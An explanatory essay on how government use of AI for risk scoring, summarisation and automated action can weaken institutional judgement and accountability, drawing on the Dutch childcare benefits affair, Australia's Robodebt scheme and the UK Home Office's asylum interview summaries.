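# Democratic security and AI in the state: how convenience can erode institutional judgement

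## What democratic security means and how governments use AI

Democratic security is the idea that a society's safety depends on working democratic institutions, rights and the rule of law, as well as on force. The phrase comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the institutions this idea relies on, such as benefits offices, courts, prisons and border posts. Most of these uses save time. It is an open question whether they also make public bodies worse at judging cases and harder to hold to account.

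The phrase "democratic security" dates from October 1993, when the leaders of the Council of Europe's member states met in Vienna. The Cold War had ended, the former Yugoslavia was at war, and formerly communist states wanted to join. In the *Vienna Declaration* (1993), the leaders wrote that Europe could become "a vast area of democratic security". New members would need free elections, free media, protection for national minorities and a legal system that respected human rights. The leaders also called training administrative staff an essential condition for the transition in Central and Eastern Europe, so competent officials were part of the idea from the beginning.

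Alain Berset, the Council's Secretary General, has since made the phrase central to the organisation's work. In his annual report, the Council of Europe's *The New Democratic Pact for Europe in Times of Rupture* (2026), Berset compares democratic security to a building: it rests on human rights, democracy forms its walls, and the rule of law is the roof that shelters the rest. It protects people, he writes, by "keeping power subject to democratic accountability". His fear, which Leblanc, in *Secretary General of Council of Europe defines democratic security*, reported from a speech of October 2025, is a continent with "stronger militaries but weaker democracies". (In Colombia the same phrase names something else, President Álvaro Uribe's policy of 2003 for extending state control against guerrillas and the drug trade.)

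Berset's chapter on AI deals mostly with disinformation, digital education, discrimination and cybercrime. It gives less space to officials' own reliance on AI, but this is also a matter of democratic security, because power can stay answerable only if somebody understands how officials use it.

### Judgement and accountability

Institutional judgement is the ability of a public body's people, together, to weigh a case or policy and notice when an answer is wrong. In a benefits office, for example, one caseworker may know that a local employer fills in its payslips oddly, a supervisor may remember the last rule change that cut off the wrong people, and a lawyer may know which refusals the tribunal keeps overturning. None of them could run the office alone, and no manual contains everything they know. *AI's real danger is what it does well*, a June 2026 essay by Šucha in Social Europe, goes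 further and argues that a ministry, court or regulator is accumulated judgement, which took decades to build and which a single budget cycle can destroy. That may overstate it, since laws and files outlast the staff who wrote them, but people are still needed to notice when a procedure produces mistakes.

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify what they did to a forum. The forum can ask further questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The usual source for this definition is Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The actor may be one civil servant or a whole agency, and the forum may be a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine or a resignation to bad publicity or having the decision overturned.

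Bovens's definition of accountability requires possible consequences because they distinguish a real account from information given voluntarily. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because bodies such as ombudsmen often get wrongs put right without any formal power to punish. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, so a government that published all its algorithms would not be accountable for them if no court, auditor or parliament examined them.

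Judgement and accountability depend on each other. An official who never formed a view of a case cannot justify the decision to a court, however strong the court's powers. An office that nobody questions also has less reason to maintain good judgement.

### Classification, summarisation and action

*Classification* means using a model to give a person or case a score, label or flag. The usual tool is a predictive model, a program that finds patterns in past cases with known outcomes and uses them to estimate the outcome of a new one. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the US Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess the "potential for misconduct" of newly admitted inmates. The result would help to decide who goes into high-security confinement. Sanders and Schneier add that prisons have sorted inmates by statistics for decades,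 often with biased and ineffective systems.

*Summarisation* means using a language model to replace a long record with a short text that an official reads. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. With further training, it can write, translate and answer questions. For example, the file for a disability benefits claim may hold years of medical records. Sanders and Schneier suggest in their 2025 essay *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security) that AI could do a preliminary review of such documents to speed up decisions. The simplest version would be a one-page summary for the examiner.

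*Action* is the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps with software tools, such as sending a letter or changing a record. Most new agents are language models connected to other programs. The model receives a goal, chooses a step, carries it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or someone stops it. An early government example is Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Estonia is adding a language model that can look things up across the state's data systems to answer residents' more complicated questions. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government bodies. Looking up information is a mild form of action compared with changing an entry in a benefits register,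 which directly affects a person.

In practice, systems often combine these functions. Many government uses of AI involve none of them, including translation and much of NASA's scientific work.

### Why "AI" is too broad a word

Systems with the same function can reach their outputs in different ways, and the method affects what an overseer can check. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems into five types. They separate one type from another only when the technical difference affects something that matters for good government, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic.

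| Type | Where its behaviour comes from | Example | What an overseer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Rules that people wrote | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefits eligibility | The rules, though thousands of them may interact in ways nobody can follow |
| Glass-box | Rules learned from data, in a form experts can read | The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 | The weight that each factor carries |
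| Black-box | Patterns learned from data that even experts cannot read | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener (a private case), which penalised references to women's colleges | Behaviour under test |
| General-purpose | Broad training, usually by an outside supplier, before any government task | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips | Behaviour under test, plus whatever the supplier discloses |
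| Agentic | A general-purpose model that acts over many steps | Estonia's Bürokratt, as planned | Conduct while the system runs |

Rystrøm and colleagues then screened the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and tried to identify which type of system each of the remaining 91 had studied. They could not tell for 50 papers (55%). In 31%, the system used to motivate the research was of a different type from the one examined, and in 41% the conclusions were broader than the evidence allowed. These counts are probably too low, because a second reader could remove a first reader's criticisms but could not add new ones.

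This matters because findings about one kind of AI may not apply to another. An experiment in which officials defer too readily to a risk score is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, for a single number from a narrow model. A language model produces a fluent paragraph with reasons, which may well be more persuasive than a number, and those reasons need not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Anyone who reads only that "officials over-trust AI" cannot know which situation the researchers tested. None of the 91 papers studied agents, partly because recent work has had little time to collect citations. Findings about a person who checks each output do not carry over to a system that takes many steps between checks. Broad claims about "AI in government" therefore deserve some suspicion, whether the writer is alarmed or enthusiastic.

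### How much governments use AI

The largest count comes from the US government's inventory of federal AI uses, which lists 3,611 in the edition updated in April 2026. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that agencies class 445 of them as "high-impact", which means roughly that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects.

The growth rate of reported federal AI uses depends on which 2024 count is the baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from an initial 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a 2024 count of about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to new reporting of research projects, according to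 FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Excluding NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses.

The inventory also combines planned, trial, working and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies have deployed or piloted, about half the total, and lists summarisation, predictive modelling and chatbots among the common kinds. Many uses affect people directly. According to Brookings, 54% of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement, and about half of the Social Security Administration's uses help with services and benefits processing.

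The list also understates the true scale because it omits the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. More important, it counts tools rather than the decisions they affect. According to FedScoop, White House budget official Eric Ueland told a conference that more than three quarters of the major agencies had reported giving at least one big commercial chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A chatbot available to that many people could shape more of a government's daily work than a hundred specialist tools in laboratories.

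Figures for countries outside the United States are smaller and older. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, examined 200 uses across 11 functions of government, from tax administration to the courts. These uses are concentrated in public services, civic participation and justice, with few in policy evaluation, though the OECD warns that its sample does not represent all government AI. The report also cites two larger databases, which in March 2025 held nearly 1,500 uses in the European Union and about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments often adopt AI piecemeal, without overall coordination.

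### Why governments adopt it

Delays in public administration harm people. In their 2025 essay, Sanders and Schneier cite estimates that about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and that the immigration courts have a backlog of millions of cases. The OECD describes similar pressure on justice systems around the world, where caseloads are growing while budgets and court staff remain limited. If a model could safely shorten these waits, refusing to use it would also harm people.

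Some uses of AI bring benefits without requiring anyone to give up a judgement. US border officers can use an AI translation system when no human interpreter is available. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that a human interpreter reads physical cues and social context better, but without the system an officer often could not talk to the traveller at all. The federal inventory lists 70 translation uses, up from 58 a year earlier.

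Caputo, a legal scholar, argues that government was hard to scrutinise long before AI. Agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap". In one of his examples, changing a single number in the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Very few citizens could check such a document. A language model that searches the record and pulls out the assumptions behind a conclusion could help the overseers as much as the agency. The OECD's sample modestly supports this, since about a third of its uses have the potential to improve accountability or detect anomalies.

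Much of this is still unproven. The figure on disability deaths measures the harm done by waiting, but it is not evidence that AI would shorten the wait. Sanders and Schneier themselves wrote in 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had produced little in savings and few successful examples of automation. Still, it is fairer to compare AI with public offices as they are, many of them slow and already opaque, than with an ideal official who has ample time to read each file.

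### How reasonable uses could add up

Suppose the imaginary benefits office buys three tools over three years. A predictive model ranks claims by risk, and caseworkers check the highest-ranked ones most closely. A language model summarizes each file in one page. An agent writes and sends the routine letters. Each tool passes a separate review and saves hours of work.

Then a claimant appeals, and the tribunal asks why the office refused her. The caseworker read the page instead of the file, looked for problems because the score was high, and never saw the letter. Everyone acted reasonably, but no one in the office can explain from their own knowledge why the claim failed. The colleague who would have spotted the odd payslip has not opened a payslip in a year.

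The same office might instead spend the hours it saves on its hardest cases, keep a record of every step, and catch errors it used to miss. The claim at issue is that individually reasonable uses of AI can together weaken a public body's judgement and accountability, and that a government that reviews its systems one at a time may not notice.

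## Classification: how scores and flags decide who gets attention

The first tool in the imaginary benefits office was a predictive model that ranks claims by risk. The office cannot examine every claim closely, and a model is a reasonable way to choose which ones to examine. But several people make choices on the way from the old files to a decision about a claim, and the caseworker makes only the last one.

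### From old records to the caseworker's desk

To build a score, a data team first decides which years of closed claims to use and which facts about claimants to include. Whoever designed the claim form has already limited the choice of facts, because the team can only use what the form asked for.

Next, somebody picks the target, the outcome that the model will predict. Managers may want to predict fraud, but fraud involves intent, and few old files contain a proper finding of intent. The office probably has a complete record of overpayments. If an analyst uses that as the target instead, honest mistakes will count the same as lies. People with irregular shifts will tend to score high, because their income is hard to report correctly. An analyst can make this choice in an afternoon, just because one column in the database had fewer gaps than another.

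Developers, often at an outside supplier, then train the model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the past outcomes as closely as possible. The developers decide how to measure the fit, including whether a missed fraud counts as a worse error than a false alarm.

A score has no effect until a manager sets a threshold, the value above which the office flags a claim. Managers also decide who comes first in the queue of flagged claims and whether payments continue in the meantime. For someone who lives on the benefit, the decision on payments may matter more than the score, the threshold or their place in the queue.

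Finally, a caseworker opens the file. She may have full legal power to clear the claim, and researchers have run trials on how well officials use that power when they can see a risk score. But she sees only the files in her queue, and if she never opens an unflagged one, she cannot notice the fraud that the model misses.

### What a threshold does

Suppose the office receives a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It catches 8,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claims. The office now has 57,500 flagged claims, and roughly six out of seven come from people who have done nothing wrong.

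The cause is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Honest claimants are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the frauds. If only 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would be right about 1.6% of the time. A supplier could still truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate. (A program that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate.)

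The model is still useful. A caseworker who picked claims at random would find one fraud per hundred files, but with the flags she finds about fourteen. A flag is a good reason to review a claim, but stopping a payment because of one would be a serious mistake.

Moving the threshold changes who bears the errors. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same model.

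| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| Middle | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Low | 9,500 | 500 | 198,000 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 3,000 more frauds and flags 39,600 more honest people, about 13 for each extra fraud. Lowering it from middle to low flags 99 more honest people for each extra fraud. Whether either trade is worth making depends on how bad it is to lose public money, how bad it is to fall under suspicion, and what the office does to people it suspects. These are political questions, and neither the data nor better engineering can settle them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes whether a system pursues its objectives well from "by what right those objectives are set", and a threshold is a small, concrete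 case of that distinction.

In practice, an office may choose its threshold based on its staffing budget. If it can check only 15,000 claims, it will choose the high threshold, whatever anyone there thinks about fairness.

### How discretion moves to the designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), well before modern machine learning. They begin with the "street-level" official, who meets citizens and has real room to decide. In a "screen-level" office, staff work through a computer that has already determined most of the decision. In a "system-level" office, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and a person steps in only when a citizen complains.

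Their main example is Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many of their students, telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and set the grant case by case. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, so each new function left the officials less to decide. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, although the law still made them responsible for assessing the application. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officials. Ten years later the form processors were being phased out too, as students began to enter their own data.

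Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague word in a statute will mean in code. In the grants system, designers based the algorithm for travel expenses on a reading of the rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects more people than a street-level official's because the system applies it to every case.

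Bovens and Zouridis base their argument on large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed if-then rules to thousands of similar files, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. A later chapter by Zouridis, Bovens and a co-author (2020) extends the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

A trained model's threshold for flagging people is harder for a court to review than a rule that a designer has coded. The court can compare the coded rule with the statute, as the Dutch court did, but statutes rarely state how many honest people an office may investigate for each fraud it finds.

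### When old flags train the next model

An office discovers fraud only in the claims it checks. Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 500,000 claims, exactly 1% of them fraudulent. For years the office has checked 10% of claims in the north and 2% in the south. If its checks catch every fraudulent claim they cover, it will have recorded 500 frauds in the north and 100 in the south.

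If a data team trains a model on those records and treats every unchecked claim as honest, the north will appear five times as risky. Guided by the model, the office will check more claims there and find more fraud, so the records used to train the next model will contain even more fraud cases from the north. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, and the model may look accurate throughout, because the office tests it against the same lopsided records.

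A fairly cheap remedy is for the office to check a random sample of all claims, flagged or not, and use the results to estimate the true rates. Managers may resist because random checks find little fraud per hour of work.

Records can also go wrong when nobody removes a suspicion that turned out to be false. The Dutch tax authority kept a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, and the country's data protection regulator fined it €3.7 million for doing so. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) quotes the regulator's chairman as saying that for more than six years people "were often wrongly labeled as fraudsters". According to a summary by ComplyCloud, a compliance company, staff often failed to record that an investigation had found no sign of fraud. This doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on these records, but a model trained on such a list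 would treat people whom the authority had cleared as examples of fraudsters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The same tax authority did use a trained model on parents who applied for childcare benefit. The law firm Clifford Chance describes it as a self-learning algorithm that built risk profiles to spot fraud, in *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022). The authority also used data on dual nationality for automatic classification in its risk system, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. The regulator found that the authority did not need the data for this purpose and should have deleted it in January 2014. In May 2018 the authority still held such entries for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator fined the authority €2.75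 million in 2021.

The authority therefore automated the choice of whom to suspect, while officials and the rules they enforced determined what happened to a family afterwards. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A parliamentary inquiry later examined fraud policy as a whole. Its report, published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication site, concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, in a political and social climate that had hardened. A speech marking the report's delivery, published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, said that the checks and balances had not worked, that nobody had taken up the warning signals, and that people who fought the system had practically no chance from the start.

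The inquiry counted parliament and the courts, which were the safeguards, among those that failed, so the harm should not be attributed to software evading oversight. A better model would have selected different families, but they would have been treated just as harshly.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software without machine learning to calculate welfare debts. The Department of Human Services compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income benefit recipients had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt.

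Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The average was the wrong figure to use because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

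The department had compared these records for years. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. In effect, it lowered the threshold so far that almost any discrepancy could trigger a notice, and it removed the caseworker's review.

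A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, explained why this was unlikely to pay. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says that earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. The commission also heard evidence that welfare fraud was "miniscule", so the base rate was very low. Designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, and those who didn't had their income averaged. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaged income.

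The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, identified the flaw at the beginning, warning in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials then left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet and falsely wrote that the method of calculation would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, from an investigation that began in April 2025, found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing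 the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct.

That second deception helps explain why parliament had so little effect. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. When a Senate committee criticised the scheme, ministers responded by citing the Ombudsman's report.

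The tribunal that hears benefits appeals ruled against averaging several times. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept using averaging. Nobody published rulings at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. When a woman went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. Conceding individual cases is an easy way to protect a faulty rule as long as each claimant fights alone. In November 2019, as it was settling a second court case, the government dropped debts based only on averaging. Its Solicitor-General had already advised that averages could not prove a debt.

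Staff had little power to stop the scheme. Managers under pressure to find savings told compliance officers to send people back to the website. Proposals from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when the agency designs new programmes, and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials.

### Are human officials any better?

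Defenders of scoring can rightly reply that the old way of sorting people was flawed, and Bovens and Zouridis supply some of the best evidence. When street-level officials decided Dutch student grants, a head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Two students in the same position could receive different grants without knowing it. Software that applies the criteria cannot count a chance sighting of a car against a student, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions were legally much sounder when expert systems fully supported them.

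A written threshold or rule also has an advantage over a hunch because an outsider can read it, test it and argue about it. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the people affected and refund them, whereas nobody could list the students who lost money because an official disliked their car.

But people can inspect a threshold only if the agency lets them. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) reports that France's family benefits agency at first refused to release the code of its welfare-scoring system, arguing that this would "give fraudsters the keys". The US tax service will not disclose how it trained the model that helps select people for audit. The worry about fraudsters has some basis, since a claimant who knew the exact threshold could try to stay just below it. But it is a much weaker reason for withholding the target,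 the error rates or the number of honest people flagged, because none of these would help anyone cheat.

Consistency also makes each mistake more harmful, because a bad target or averaging rule affects every case. A prejudiced official harms only the people whose cases he handles, and a colleague may decide differently. Scoring is therefore likely to be better than human sorting when someone outside the design team checks the design choices early and has the power to stop the system. Robodebt ran for more than four years, even though its written rule was simple and lawyers had spotted the problem before it started.

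## Summarisation: when officials read the summary instead of the file

While a risk score affects which files a caseworker opens, a summary affects how much of a file she reads, and so what she knows when she decides. In one of the best-documented examples, the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has used a language model since April 2026 to summarise its interviews with people seeking asylum.

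### From fifty pages to one

In an asylum interview, an official asks a claimant, often through an interpreter, why they fear returning home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). To summarise it, software sends a language model written instructions, called a prompt, followed by the transcript. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the prompt, the transcript and the summary so far. The software adds a likely word and repeats the process until the summary is finished. Nothing compares the finished summary with the transcript unless developers add a separate check.

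A 500-word summary of a 15,000-word transcript is about 97% shorter, and nobody has written a rule for what to leave out. The prompt may ask for the main events and the claimant's reasons for fear, but what the model treats as a main event depends largely on its training. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, warns in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a further risk of misinterpretation. It also points out that updating the model can change how the tool behaves.

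### Invention, omission and slant

Suppose a man tells the interviewer that police detained him in 2019 and again in 2021. He cannot remember the month of the first arrest. On page 37 he mentions that during the second detention an officer kept asking about his brother, a union organiser. A summary of this interview could go wrong in three ways.

The summary could contain an invention, such as a third arrest. An official who doubts it can search the transcript and find no mention of it. Some inventions get through, but people tend to discover them when they look for the source. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes a refusal letter to a Moroccan woman who had fled a violent husband. The letter relied on a Home Office country policy note of July 2021, but the tribunal judge discovered that nobody could locate such a note. Nobody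 has proven that an AI tool produced the reference.

The summary could also slant the emphasis: "He claims that police detained him twice but could not say when the first arrest took place." Every part of that sentence is true, yet the words "claims" and "but" make a forgotten month the main point of the interview. To notice this, an official has to read the relevant pages and judge whether the sentence reflects them fairly.

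Or the summary could omit the officer's questions about the brother. This may be the most important fact in the file, because it suggests a reason for the police to come looking for the man again. An omission leaves no suspicious sentence for the official to check, so the only sure way to find it is to read the transcript.

Reading the whole transcript to check a summary for omissions uses up the time the summary saved. In the Home Office's pilot, officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than officials without one, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. An official who also reads the whole transcript is back to about 72 minutes, plus the time spent reading the summary.

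Officials who conducted the interview themselves are in a better position, since they may remember the brother. In a survey for the borders inspector, published in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% of decision-makers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same official conducts the interview and decides the claim. But the inspection also found that 42% of decision-makers were leaving each year, typically after about 11 months in the role. Officials who inherit their files have no memory of the interview to compare with the summary.

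### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search answers officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country by finding and summarising the department's country notes.

For the summarisation pilot, the Home Office compared 60 decision-makers who had the tool with 15 who did not, over eight weeks in May and June 2024. It ran a second phase in the autumn, with 45 who had the tool and 15 who did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The policy search pilot, from October to December, had 50 users and a comparison group of 30. Its users saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 while preparing for the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

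In both pilots, the Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. None of the 11 people it interviewed about the summarisation tool thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so their answers are weak evidence. The Home Office acknowledges that it chose the offices by availability, relied on participants' own reports, and had too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants.

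The Home Office reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This figure is often quoted, but only 26 people answered the survey, so it represents about six of them. The 5% who doubted the accuracy of the policy search tool were about two people out of 39.

More importantly, technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers saw any, and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. At most, the Home Office showed that a language model does no visible harm to decisions when a specialist discards its bad summaries. The saving of 23 minutes also doesn't account for the specialists' time.

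The designers of the summarisation tool decided not to link sentences in the summaries to pages of the transcript, to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result. The policy search tool does give references, and its designers expected officials to open the full country note. But the notes are digests of other people's reports, so Open Rights Group describes the tool's output as summaries of summaries. An official may check the reference, find that the note supports the tool's summary, and still not know what the original report contained.

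### The rollout and the 203 checked summaries

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool by July 2025, and the summarisation tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. In October 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation using parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. It reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so the failure rates below apply only to this system and its prompt, which the Home Office has refused to publish.

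Open Rights Group found that Home Office specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July, and that the department does not tell claimants when it has used AI to summarise their case. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports the specialists' results, which come from a freedom of information reply. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The other 19 have no stated result, and if all of them failed, the rate would be 32%.

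The Home Office told its questioner that a summary fails if the specialist judges it not useful for getting to know the case, or scores it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A low relevance score cannot by itself fail a summary, though a specialist might still judge a summary not useful because of a large gap. The 45 failures are therefore mainly evidence about inaccuracy and usefulness, and provide little evidence of how often the tool leaves out something like the officer's questions about the brother.

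If the Home Office had picked the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries would probably lie between about 17% and 28%. This 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the sample's 22% failure rate, with a small upward correction because failures are the minority. The standard error is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 203, or about 2.9 percentage points.

But neither Illingworth's account of the replies nor Open Rights Group's summary shows that the selection was random. Open Rights Group calls it "dip sampling", a British term for checking a selection of cases, which may or may not be chosen at random. If specialists focused on summaries that colleagues had complained about, the true rate is lower than 22%. If they chose short and simple interviews, it is probably higher. The interval accounts only for random sampling error and cannot correct for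 either kind of selection.

According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them. That is 15% of the original 203. If the second reviewers have the final say, 15% is the better estimate, with an interval of about 11% to 20%, again assuming random selection. Open Rights Group acknowledges that the exact procedure is unclear.

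Both rates are higher than the 9% of summaries that specialists removed in the pilot, and Open Rights Group concludes that the tool makes more errors in live use. That may be true, but the two tests used different standards. Missing information was a reason to discard a summary in the pilot but is not enough on its own in live use, where a summary can now also fail for being unhelpful. The first change lowers the rate and the second raises it, and nobody outside the Home Office can tell which has the larger effect.

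The 0.3% figure is also uncertain. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the estimate assumes one for each of the roughly 17,500 cases it handles a month, or 70,000 over four months. Many of those cases may not have needed a new summary, so the real share could be several times higher. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of the error rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative for 70,000 summaries as for 10,000. But the small share matters for the people concerned, because almost all summaries now reach decision-makers unchecked, whereas in the pilot a specialist read every one first.

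### What the Home Office replies

The Home Office's main response is that the tool does not make decisions. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, described it as "an aid to case working" in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. In an earlier answer, he said that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the pilots' methods.

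Illingworth objects that the promise to read everything conflicts with the claimed saving. The 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reviewing transcripts, so on this view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read the details faster, and pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. But reading 50 pages in two thirds of the time probably means skimming some of them, and a summary that omits page 37 gives the reader no reason to slow down there.

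The routine quality checks do not cover the summary itself. A caseworker who spots a bad one can write to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If anything like 22% of summaries were failing, caseworkers rarely noticed or reported the problem. Norris told Parliament in April that the Home Office was still testing the policy search tool, but Electronic Immigration Network reports that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped. The department plans no independent audit because it says the tools are still at an early stage, although it has already given them to every caseworker.

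The asylum system shows little sign so far of getting faster. According to Open Rights Group's analysis of Home Office data, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Many other things affect these figures, including staff turnover, so they do not show that the tool slows anyone down. But they also do not confirm the 23-minute result, which still comes only from a small pilot.

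### The legal opinion and the inspector

Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion on the tools, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, and published it in March 2026. According to the opinion, the law requires a decision-maker to examine all the material facts when judging whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. Both tools write new text for the official to read, and so may leave out a fact that the law required the official to consider.

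The lawyers then looked for safeguards that would catch such a loss. They found no way to trace a sentence of the interview summary back to the transcript. They assumed the same of the policy search tool, although the Home Office's evaluation mentions references. Claimants could not correct a summary because they did not know it existed. Illingworth points out that this is odd, since claimants may correct the record of the interview itself. Claimants are also most likely to spot an omission, because they know what they said.

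On this basis the lawyers identified several possible breaches of law:

- Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman treatment, and obliges a state to examine rigorously whether someone would face either if it sent them home. The lawyers think that decisions which rely on inaccurate or incomplete summaries, without safeguards, would be unlikely to meet that standard.
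- English public law requires a minister to make reasonable enquiries before acting, a duty known as *Tameside* after a case of 1976. For the Home Office this would include finding out how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions.
- A court can also strike down a decision because of a serious flaw in the reasoning behind it. An official who relied on the summary at the expense of the file would risk that.

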